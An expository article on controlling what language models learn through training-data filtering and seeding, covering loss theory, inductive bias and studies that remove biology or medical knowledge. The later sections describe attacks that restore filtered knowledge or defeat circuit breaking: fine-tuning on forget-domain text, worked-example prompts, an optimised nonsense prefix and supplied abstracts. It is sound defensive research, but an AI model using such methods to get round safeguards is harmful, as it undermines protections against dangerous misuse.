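# Steering What a Model Learns by Restricting or Seeding Its Training Data

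## What training data can and cannot set

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model acquires its abilities and habits. For a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, they are mostly text, including web pages, books, code, and, increasingly, documents written by other models. Developers choose this material, which gives them some control over the finished model. They can withhold a subject, such as the handling of dangerous pathogens, in the hope that the model never learns it. This is usually called filtering, and it includes both removing whole documents and hiding individual words from the learning process. Developers can also add documents, usually synthetic ones, to bias what the model comes to believe or do, which is called seeding. Both methods affect the model only through training, so their effects depend a good deal on how training uses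 the data.

### Prediction and counting

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which output goes with which input. The open models that the K2 Team (2026) released with *K2-Horizon* have between one billion and 379 billion parameters. An algorithm sets the parameters, starting from random values. Over trillions of tokens, it compares the model's predictions with the token that actually comes next and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

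The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of tokens z₁, z₂, and so on, with q standing for the probability the model gives, it is

L = − Σₜ log q(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

averaged over all the texts in the training set. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the various methods of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from this one process, training a predictor on a very large corpus. He is OpenAI's chief scientist.

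Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by token A 70 times and token B 30 times. If the model gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q, its average loss on those next tokens is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.611, when q = 0.7, where the slope −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q) is zero. The model therefore minimizes its loss by giving A and B probabilities equal to their frequencies after the phrase.

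The same holds for every phrase at once. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) writes the loss as the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model's parameters. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies and reaches zero only when they match after every context in the corpus. The proofs concern a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, but *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) sets up the objective the same way for transformers, the design behind most current language models.

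### The stages of training

Developers train models in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, is by far the largest. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and credits this stage with most of the model's knowledge and its general language ability.

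Midtraining continues with the same objective, but on selected or specially written documents. In this case it used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with a larger share of long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

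In post-training, the model learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), from people's preferences between answers, or from reward (reinforcement learning). The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning on its largest model separately in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning. The model attempted tasks, a verifier scored the outcomes, and training reinforced the successful attempts. The team then merged the five models into one and trained it on supervised examples. Fine-tuning, more broadly, means any further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, including training by outsiders who download the parameters.

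*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training amounts to choosing data, since fine-tuning and learning from human preferences both work by changing the effective distribution of data the model is trained on. The paper also stresses that data affect behaviour indirectly. They shape the path of training, which shapes the model's internal structure, and behaviour in new situations depends on that structure.

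### Ways to intervene

Since the loss is a sum over tokens, most interventions on data amount to editing the sum.

Leaving documents out of the training data removes their terms from the training loss, along with the contexts they contain. If a developer removes the 30 documents in which B follows the phrase, B's frequency after the phrase falls to 0 and the other continuation's rises to 1.

Masking is more selective because it keeps the document and excludes only chosen tokens from the loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of small language models while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. Medicine was the forget domain, the subject a filter is meant to remove, and everything the filter should leave intact was the retain domain. They tested two variants. In the first, the model still reads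 medical words as context for later words but isn't trained to predict the medical words themselves. This keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still build up some representation of the medical words. In the second, a placeholder replaces each medical word, which removes that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

Repeating documents gives them proportionally more weight in training. With three copies of each B document, the data would contain 90 occurrences of B and 70 of A, and the best predicted probability for B would rise from 0.30 to 0.56.

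Adding documents introduces new terms but leaves every document with B in place. With 100 further documents in which A follows the phrase, A has 170 cases out of 200, and the best prediction moves to 0.85 for A and 0.15 for B. Bringing B down to one per cent would take 2,900 added documents with A instead of 100. Developers add text on a very large scale, but more for general ability than for any single tendency. The K2 Team generated about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining.

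Reordering differs from the other methods because it leaves the sum unchanged. Order can still affect the result, because training doesn't always reach a minimum and there is more than one it could reach. Developers therefore choose the order with some care. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), partly attributes the benefit of midtraining to curriculum learning, the idea that a good sequence of material helps a learner. The K2 Team included records of AI agents at work from the start of midtraining instead of saving them for post-training.

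### How far the counts hold

Removing every B from the training data pushes B's probability toward zero, but never to exactly zero. A language model turns raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so, as Thrampoulidis points out, no finite setting of the parameters gives any token a probability of exactly zero. If A and B are the only tokens, B has a probability of 0.7 per cent when its score is 5 below A's, and 0.005 per cent when it is 10 below. Training on A alone widens this gap, but by less and less as the remaining error shrinks.

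The probability that a model leaves on outputs absent from its training data varies a great deal in practice. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, using one control corpus that contained only correct answers. He compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a list of wrong answers, none of which appeared in the corpus. The wrong answers together received 0.3 per cent of the probability in a model of 86 million parameters and 36 per cent in a model of 3.5 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the larger one was already close to the ideal. What a small remaining probability means for a behaviour that should never occur is a separate mathematical problem.

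A second check covers a corpus that contradicts itself. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) continued the training of four existing models on short biographies of invented people. A thousand of them had two biographies each, which differed over the person's university or employer. Counting predicts 0.50 for each version. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models were just as evenly split at a somewhat lower level. When the second biography was left out, the remaining version rose to between 0.60 and 0.66, still far short of 1 even after 20 or 40 passes over the data. Part of this shortfall may come from the test prompts, which used several different wordings. Counting therefore predicted the ratio between the conflicting facts but not their absolute level.

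A model does not always reproduce the ratio of correct to incorrect answers in its training data. In his main experiment, Krestnikov gave each problem one correct and one wrong solution, equally often, so a model copying the frequencies would put half of its probability on the correct one. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model put 59 per cent there, so something other than frequency affected the result. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the figure was 49 per cent. One possible explanation is that a single arithmetic rule is easier to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov built two experiments to confirm this, but withdrew them as evidence because they turned out to measure something else.

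### Contexts the corpus never contains

All of this concerns contexts that occur in the corpus, and most of what people type into a deployed model does not. A prompt of more than a few sentences is almost certainly new, word for word, so the corpus has no frequencies for the model to copy. The model's response to such a prompt doesn't affect the training loss. The response depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one answer over others that fit its data equally well. The sources of that bias include the architecture, the training algorithm and the starting values of the parameters.

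Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, show this with a small language whose strings contain only the letters a and b. The strings follow two rules: the numbers of a and b match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a transformer on such strings, then gave it openings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa". No training string begins that way, so the loss doesn't favour any particular ending. The model still completed these openings with matching numbers in 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with zero for an untrained model. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra signal, meant to encourage this behaviour in one and disrupt it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but behaved very differently on the rule-breaking openings.

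Two models can perform identically on everything the developer measured and still respond differently to an unfamiliar prompt, which is a problem for anyone hoping to steer a model through its data. More data would make fewer prompts unfamiliar, but how fully anyone can specify in advance what a model learns is a harder question than how much data to use.

### Capability and disposition

Developers who intervene on data may want to change what a model can do or what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these capabilities and propensities, and propensities are also called dispositions. Answering questions from the US medical licensing exam is a capability, which evaluators measure by making the model try as hard as it can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) includes a test item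 that illustrates a disposition. The model chooses between ten dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A model can be able to work this out and still take the certain ten because it tends to avoid risk.

More capability never hurts on a task, but a disposition can be too strong or too weak. On this item, for example, a reckless model and a timid one both choose badly.

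A model that declines every medical question looks, from its answers, much like a model without medical knowledge. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, similarly distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and note that much of post-training only suppresses. A fair test of filtering therefore has to push the model to use any relevant capability it has. A test of seeding has to leave several actions open and see which one the model takes.

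The counting example fits dispositions better than capabilities. Raising A from 0.70 to 0.85 changes a tendency, but the model can still produce B. A capability rarely depends on one continuation. It draws on many facts and skills spread over many documents, some outside the forget domain, so no single frequency in the corpus measures it.

Models can also combine facts from their training data to draw and use conclusions, even when those facts are not in the prompt. This is called out-of-context reasoning, an idea that goes back to *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023). In an example from that paper, retold in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the training documents said that a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, and the model answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. The models tested in *Taken out of context* failed at such tasks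 with the standard fine-tuning set-up, but began to succeed once the training set also included paraphrases of the descriptions. Seeding relies on this ability to turn descriptions into behavior, but the same ability could undermine filtering, because a model might infer the removed material from what remains.

That leaves three empirical questions. What does a model lose when developers leave a subject out of its training data, and how hard is the loss to undo? How do added documents change a model's behaviour, and does the change last through later training? Can either method rule out a behaviour, or only make it less likely?

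## Why a fully specified model has nothing left to learn

A developer who wanted complete control over a model could, in principle, write down the right response to every possible input. No prompt would then be unfamiliar, so there would be no reason to train a model.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a practical reason to let a machine learn rather than program it entirely by hand. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill it, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a simple "child" program and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments.

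Turing accepted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing also addressed the apparent paradox of how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, and only the more modest rules that the machine picks up along the way can change. A developer today can likewise write every line of the training algorithm without knowing what the trained parameters will compute.

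Turing also did not think anyone could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. For example, a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones fails when both appear together. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to specify an answer for each. Any real specification is therefore partial, and something else has to determine the remaining answers.

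### A table with eight rows

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalize.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it reeks. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each can be tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from bowls to labels. The table shows one possible set of five labels, and the same set with two withheld.

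| Temperature | Colour | Smell | Five labels | Two withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | dull | fresh | not tasty | not tasty |
| cold | dull | reeking | not tasty | not tasty |
| cold | bright | fresh | not tasty | not tasty |
| cold | bright | reeking | – | – |
| hot | dull | fresh | tasty | – |
| hot | dull | reeking | tasty | – |
| hot | bright | fresh | – | – |
| hot | bright | reeking | – | – |
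| **Functions that fit** | | | **8** | **32** |

Five labels leave three rows open, so 2³ = 8 functions fit the data. Four of them make the hot, bright, fresh bowl tasty and four do not, and the other two open rows split the same way. A learner that goes only by agreement with the data can repeat the five labels it has seen, but it has no basis for guessing the other three.

Suppose the learner has a bias: it assumes that exactly one feature decides whether something is tasty. There are six such rules, two for each feature, and only "tasty if hot" fits the five labels. The learner can therefore fill in all three unlabeled rows, and its answers will be right if the assumption is true.

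With all eight labels, only one function fits the data, and a lookup table can state it. A learner might still find a shorter description, such as "tasty if hot" instead of eight entries, but it would give the same answers.

Withholding data has the opposite effect. Without the labels for the two hot bowls, 2⁵ = 32 functions fit, including all eight that fitted before and 24 new ones, so the deletion has ruled out nothing. The learner's predictions for hot bowls now depend on its bias. A learner that takes the simplest rule available, including constant rules, will choose "never tasty". The learner that assumes that a single feature decides the label will still predict that hot bowls are tasty, although it was trained on none, because each of the other five single-feature rules wrongly labels at least one of the three known cold bowls as tasty.

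### No free lunch

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that no bias works best everywhere, a result now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. The oatmeal table gives a small example. Whatever a learner guesses for the three open rows, it makes no mistakes under one of the eight remaining functions, one mistake under three, two under another three, and three under the last. Averaged over the eight functions, every learner gets half of the open rows wrong.

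The general result depends on weighting every possible target function equally, counting errors only on inputs outside the training set, and using a suitably symmetric measure of error, such as a count of right and wrong answers. Under these conditions, even perverse methods do as well on average as sensible ones. For example, cross-validation, a standard technique, holds back part of the data and picks the learning method that does best on it, but picking the method that does worst gives the same average performance.

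The assumption of equal weights is the obvious weak point. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the seen cases carry no information about them, so the assumption amounts to a world in which nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report this criticism and add that Wolpert never justified the equal weights. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. On this account, how well a learner does depends on how closely it matches the problems it meets.

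Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that requires no weights: any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This seems to be enough for the tradeoff.

The no free lunch theorem is also compatible with one learner doing well on most problems people care about. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost all possible data are close to incompressible. At most about one string of bits in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real datasets, however, compress a great deal, and neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. The researchers reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks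 still fitted correct labels better than random ones. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and untrained models of the same kind showed a similar bias.

A problem generated by a short program can still be hard to learn. Turing described a small program, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The program is simple by Goldblum and colleagues' measure, but a learner would have little hope of finding it. Wolpert had also objected to earlier attempts to answer his theorem with algorithmic complexity, because they just assume a particular distribution of problems. His objection is fair, but the record of machine learning supports the assumption rather well.

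### The dogmatic prior

The same tension has a Bayesian form. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. For two hypotheses h and g and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | D) / P(g | D) = [P(D | h) / P(D | g)] × [P(h) / P(g)]

Suppose h starts at odds of one to a million against g, and each observation is ten times as probable under h. After six observations the two are equally probable, and after nine, h is a thousand times as probable as g. But if h starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero after any number of observations, so no observation can shift a prior with all its weight on g, often called a dogmatic prior. If g makes an observation impossible and it occurs anyway, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

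A learner of this kind is fully specified before it is given any data. Turing made the related point that learned processes cannot produce complete certainty of result, because if they did "they could not be unlearnt".

Spreading the prior evenly over all hypotheses is no better, because a useful prior has to favour some hypotheses without ruling out the rest. If each of the 256 oatmeal functions starts with the same probability, then after five labels the eight functions that still fit have probability one eighth each, and both labels are equally likely for every open row. Carnap, a philosopher of science whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, rejected such a prior because it would mean never letting past experience affect expectations.

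Ordinary neural networks don't have dogmatic priors, as far as the analogy goes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the random starting values of the parameters to a prior that is nonzero everywhere. The weight of a region of parameter settings after n examples is then

Z = ∫ exp(−n ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior and ℓ(w) is the average loss at setting w. More data can make this weight extremely small but, as with softmax, never exactly zero while the loss is finite.

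The learner's bias still matters after the data have begun to favour one solution. For large n, −log Z is roughly nℓ + λ log n, where λ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simpler rival's, but a λ that is 10 higher. The simpler solution then keeps the larger share of the probability until n reaches about 117,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not follow this Bayesian ideal, so the figure only illustrates the trade-off between fit and simplicity.

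### Does control always cost ability?

Some writers have claimed much more than the counting shows. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared the machine's owner to a slaveholder who wants a slave both clever and obedient, and concluded that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His evidence included programs that learned checkers well enough to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Moerland (2017), in *The Inverse Relation Between Prior Information And Intelligent Behaviour*, argues that the more of their own knowledge people build into a system, the less adaptive it becomes. He thinks this is because people don't understand their own skills. Nobody can list the forces that each muscle applies in picking up a bottle, for example, though almost anyone can do it.

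Steering a model through its data would be self-defeating if every gain in control reduced the model's learned ability. The oatmeal table does contain an exact trade-off: singling out one function among 256 takes eight yes/no answers, so if the developer supplies five, the learner supplies three. But ability depends on getting the remaining answers right, not on how many remain, and more labels usually help with that. A learner limited to rules in which one feature decides the answer still has three rules to choose from after the first label in the table, and only one after the first three labels.

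Wiener's own example is weaker than he suggested. The maker of the checkers programs could not control their individual moves, but the programs still followed the rules. Restricting a player to legal moves does not reduce its skill. More generally, a developer can fix one part of a model's behaviour and leave the rest to learning. Fixing one row of the oatmeal table still leaves seven open rows and 128 possible functions. Developers hope for the same result when they filter medicine out of the training data but keep biology. Unlike the rows of a table, however, subjects in a neural network share parameters, so removing one may do some damage to related subjects.

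Developers can also specify a result without specifying how to reach it. Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, describes machine learning as setting up an evaluation and then searching for whatever scores well on it. This works because it is often easier to recognize a good solution than to design one. People can label photographs of cats and dogs far more easily than they can write a program from first principles that tells the two apart. Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that search was far outperforming design in AI, though he saw some hope for design if AI systems did the designing.

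Flint is mostly concerned with where this approach fails. He imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model to predict the positions of the planets, and they can easily check its predictions. They also want it to explain the motion. Since they don't know the true explanation, they can only reward explanations that sound plausible, and the model might learn to produce those. A model can also pass every check and still fail on unchecked inputs, for example by passing on the five bowls of oatmeal that somebody checks and failing on the other three.

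### What AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero had built in

DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, one version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

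The two programs differed in more than human data, so comparing them supports Moerland less strongly than it first appears. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which Silver and colleagues found added about 1,200 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. They ran two closer comparisons. In one, they trained the same network on human games instead of self-play. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. In the other, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and used some handcrafted features. Human examples seem to have helped early on and held the programs back later, although the match against Master cannot separate the effect of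 the games from that of the features.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. Its developers gave it the rules, the board layout and a method of searching through possible moves and replies. Search raised the fully trained network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. The developers also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, so each position could stand for eight. Marcus notes that they left this assumption out for chess, where it would be false.

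Not all of this structure was necessary. AlphaZero, the multi-game successor to AlphaGo Zero, relied on the rules it was given. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed to MuZero, a later program that learned a model of the game instead and did somewhat better. Marcus's broader point still holds, since MuZero used a search method that people had designed.

The Go board is symmetric, and building that symmetry in made every game more informative. The human games specified particular moves, and a network trained on them became good at copying them. That network was the better result for someone who wanted a program that plays like a person. AlphaGo Zero came to choose corner sequences that human players had not known. Its developers had fixed what counts as winning and given up control over the style of play, which worked well because the score in Go captures everything they wanted.

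### Leaving the answers blank

Filtering is an odd case in this tradeoff because removing data specifies less. The developer leaves some of the table's answers unset and relies on the learner to get them wrong. This can be a reasonable bet when the aim is to withhold a capability. Of the 32 functions that fit the three remaining labels, only eight give the right answers for both withheld bowls. With 20 withheld answers, fewer than one completion in a million would be entirely right. But these odds assume a learner with no useful bias, and the learner that assumed a single decisive feature got both bowls right.

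A disposition is harder to remove than a capability by leaving out training data. A model that lacks a capability fails at the task, but a model in a situation with several possible actions will still take one of them. If the training data doesn't show which action to take, the choice depends on the learner's bias and whatever related material the model has seen. A developer who wants a particular tendency has to include training data that favours it.

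So a developer who lets a model learn can't also have fixed all of its answers in advance. But counting functions can't determine how much ability a model loses when a given subject is restricted. That depends on how much the subject has in common with everything else the model learns, which researchers can find out only by training models with and without that subject.

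## What a model loses when a subject is filtered out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) compared language models trained with and without knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the data. To stand in for the truly dangerous material, they chose a harmless forget domain, the biology and laboratory technique behind WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts.

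### A blocklist and a classifier

The researchers first used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to extract the subject's key terms from 24,453 documents in the forget domain, which produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. A program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the pretraining data, went straight into the training set. This step takes little compute because it only looks up words.

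Many harmless documents contain two such terms, as a public health leaflet about coughs and pathogens could. The second step therefore uses a classifier to estimate how likely each flagged document is to belong to the forget domain, and the filter removes those above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues made the classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on 198,184 labelled documents. Running it took about 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

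The classifier affected only one of the two filtered models, and only during midtraining, the last 50 billion tokens. For the 500 billion tokens of pretraining, both models relied on the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents. In midtraining, the strong filter again removed everything the blocklist flagged (9.36 per cent of documents). The weak filter removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected (4.96 per cent) and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. To reach 550 billion tokens, both filtered models were trained on some of their remaining data a second time.

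### What the filtered models still knew

Each WMDP-Bio question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50 per cent. They then compared the models in two formats. The multiple-choice prompt includes all four options. The completion-style prompt includes only the question, and the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

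The filtered models scored close to chance on completion-style questions. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it begins to represent a chosen subject. The results may differ between formats partly because a model can learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject.

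O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent net loss of general ability outside biology on four standard tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, adds in its web article *Deep Ignorance* that the strong filter lowered MMLU scores slightly, while the weak filter caused no notable loss. The group was surprised that removing so much harmless text did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That conclusion seems fair for models of this size. But the tests are fairly basic, and they could miss damage to advanced research skills that a 6.9-billion-parameter model never had.

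### Training the knowledge back in, or supplying it

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning their models on the forget-domain documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end, whereas circuit breaking soon failed. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, though it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

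This is much better than the alternatives, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the models' earlier training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. It is less clear how long the protection would last against an attacker who already has such data.

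Attackers can also change the prompt instead of the parameters. The researchers tested two such attacks. One showed the model 16 worked questions, and the other added a nonsense prefix that an algorithm had tuned to draw out correct answers. On average, filtering resisted the prefix better than circuit breaking did, but it resisted the worked questions less well.

A simpler approach is to give the model the missing information. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget-domain papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model when they had it. Filtering had removed specific facts, but the models could still read a scientific abstract and apply it.

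Circuit breaking did block this use of the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no combination held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions. This matters for a model that can search the web, because the developer's filter does not cover what the model finds there. EleutherAI also sees an advantage for companies that run their models on their own servers. They could train a model without the sensitive material and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that material.

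### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. In 2025, two groups (Maini and colleagues, and Li and colleagues) trained models on data with less toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour.

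One explanation is that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognize and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to dispositions but not to precise knowledge. A model can insult someone using common words that appear in thousands of harmless contexts, whereas a laboratory protocol depends on details that appear in few documents. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it fits the evidence from both kinds of experiment. If it is right, one can infer little from success with biology about whether filtering could remove, for example, a tendency to deceive.

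### Filtering word by word

A document filter keeps or discards each document whole, even when only a few sentences concern the forget domain. Rathi and Radford measured how often this happens with medicine in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter would therefore discard much harmless text and leave many medical passages in the documents it kept.

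A model can learn something about a subject from many short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, some of which contained the occasional French phrase.

Rathi and Radford needed token-level labels to filter individual tokens, but nobody had them. They derived the labels from the internal activity of an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. The researchers selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of them unusually strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features at all, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

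Labelling an entire corpus this way would cost too much, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text on both sides of a token, since a word such as "virus" may concern medicine or computers. Its F1 score was 0.89, where 1 means that it flags every medical token and nothing else. The corresponding document classifier scored 0.94 on the easier task of classifying whole documents.

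Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered at many levels of strictness, removing between 3 and 50 per cent of tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' biology ability less than document filtering did.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each method. For token filtering, they compared masking, which leaves the medical words visible, with removal, which blanks them out. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in the humanities or in science outside biology and medicine. Token filtering did slightly reduce performance in biology, the subject closest to the forget domain.

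The researchers also asked the largest models common health questions and had another language model grade the answers. The unfiltered model answered correctly roughly 10 to 20 times as often as the token-filtered models. The token-filtered models still used medical words, but mostly wrongly. For example, one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

### The compute slowdown

Small models do badly on medical exams with or without a filter, and exam scores are uninformative once a model is guessing. Rathi and Radford therefore also measured cross-entropy loss on medical articles and converted it into an equivalent amount of training.

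Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) reaches a medical loss L. The unfiltered models, trained at several sizes, give a curve of loss against compute. On that curve, C_b is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss L. The compute slowdown is

S = C_f / C_b

If S is 10, the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, S was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

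These ratios can be converted to model sizes, because compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters when developers split it efficiently between a bigger model and more data. A slowdown of 30 makes the 1.8-billion-parameter model equivalent, in medicine, to an unfiltered one of about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated beyond the measured points and is better read as a rough order of magnitude.

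The slowdown also grew with model size. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute. If the unfiltered models follow L = a·C^(−α) and the filtered ones L = b·C^(−β), then setting the two losses equal gives

S = (b/a)^(1/α) · C_f^(1 − β/α)

Rathi and Radford found that β is smaller than α on medical text, so extra compute helps filtered models less than unfiltered ones. The exponent of C_f is then positive, and the slowdown S rises with scale. If β were half of α, 100 times more compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

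High loss on medical text is an imperfect measure of lost medical knowledge. Masking and removal both stop the model from learning to predict medical words, so the high loss is partly a direct result of the method. In theory, a model could score badly because it rarely expects medical vocabulary, yet still know some medicine. Partly for this reason, the researchers also used exams and written answers. Those results support a large loss of ability, but they don't confirm the factor of 7,000.

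The 7,000-fold slowdown is a different measure from the amount of training needed to restore the knowledge, which Rathi and Radford tested by fine-tuning the models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with an unlearning method, which tries to erase medicine from a fully trained model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took about 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing unlearning. Undoing masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took one and a half times as many. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover in proportion to their pretraining.

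### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer may want a model to decline questions about a filtered-out subject instead of making up answers. But the model would plausibly need some knowledge of the subject to recognize those questions.

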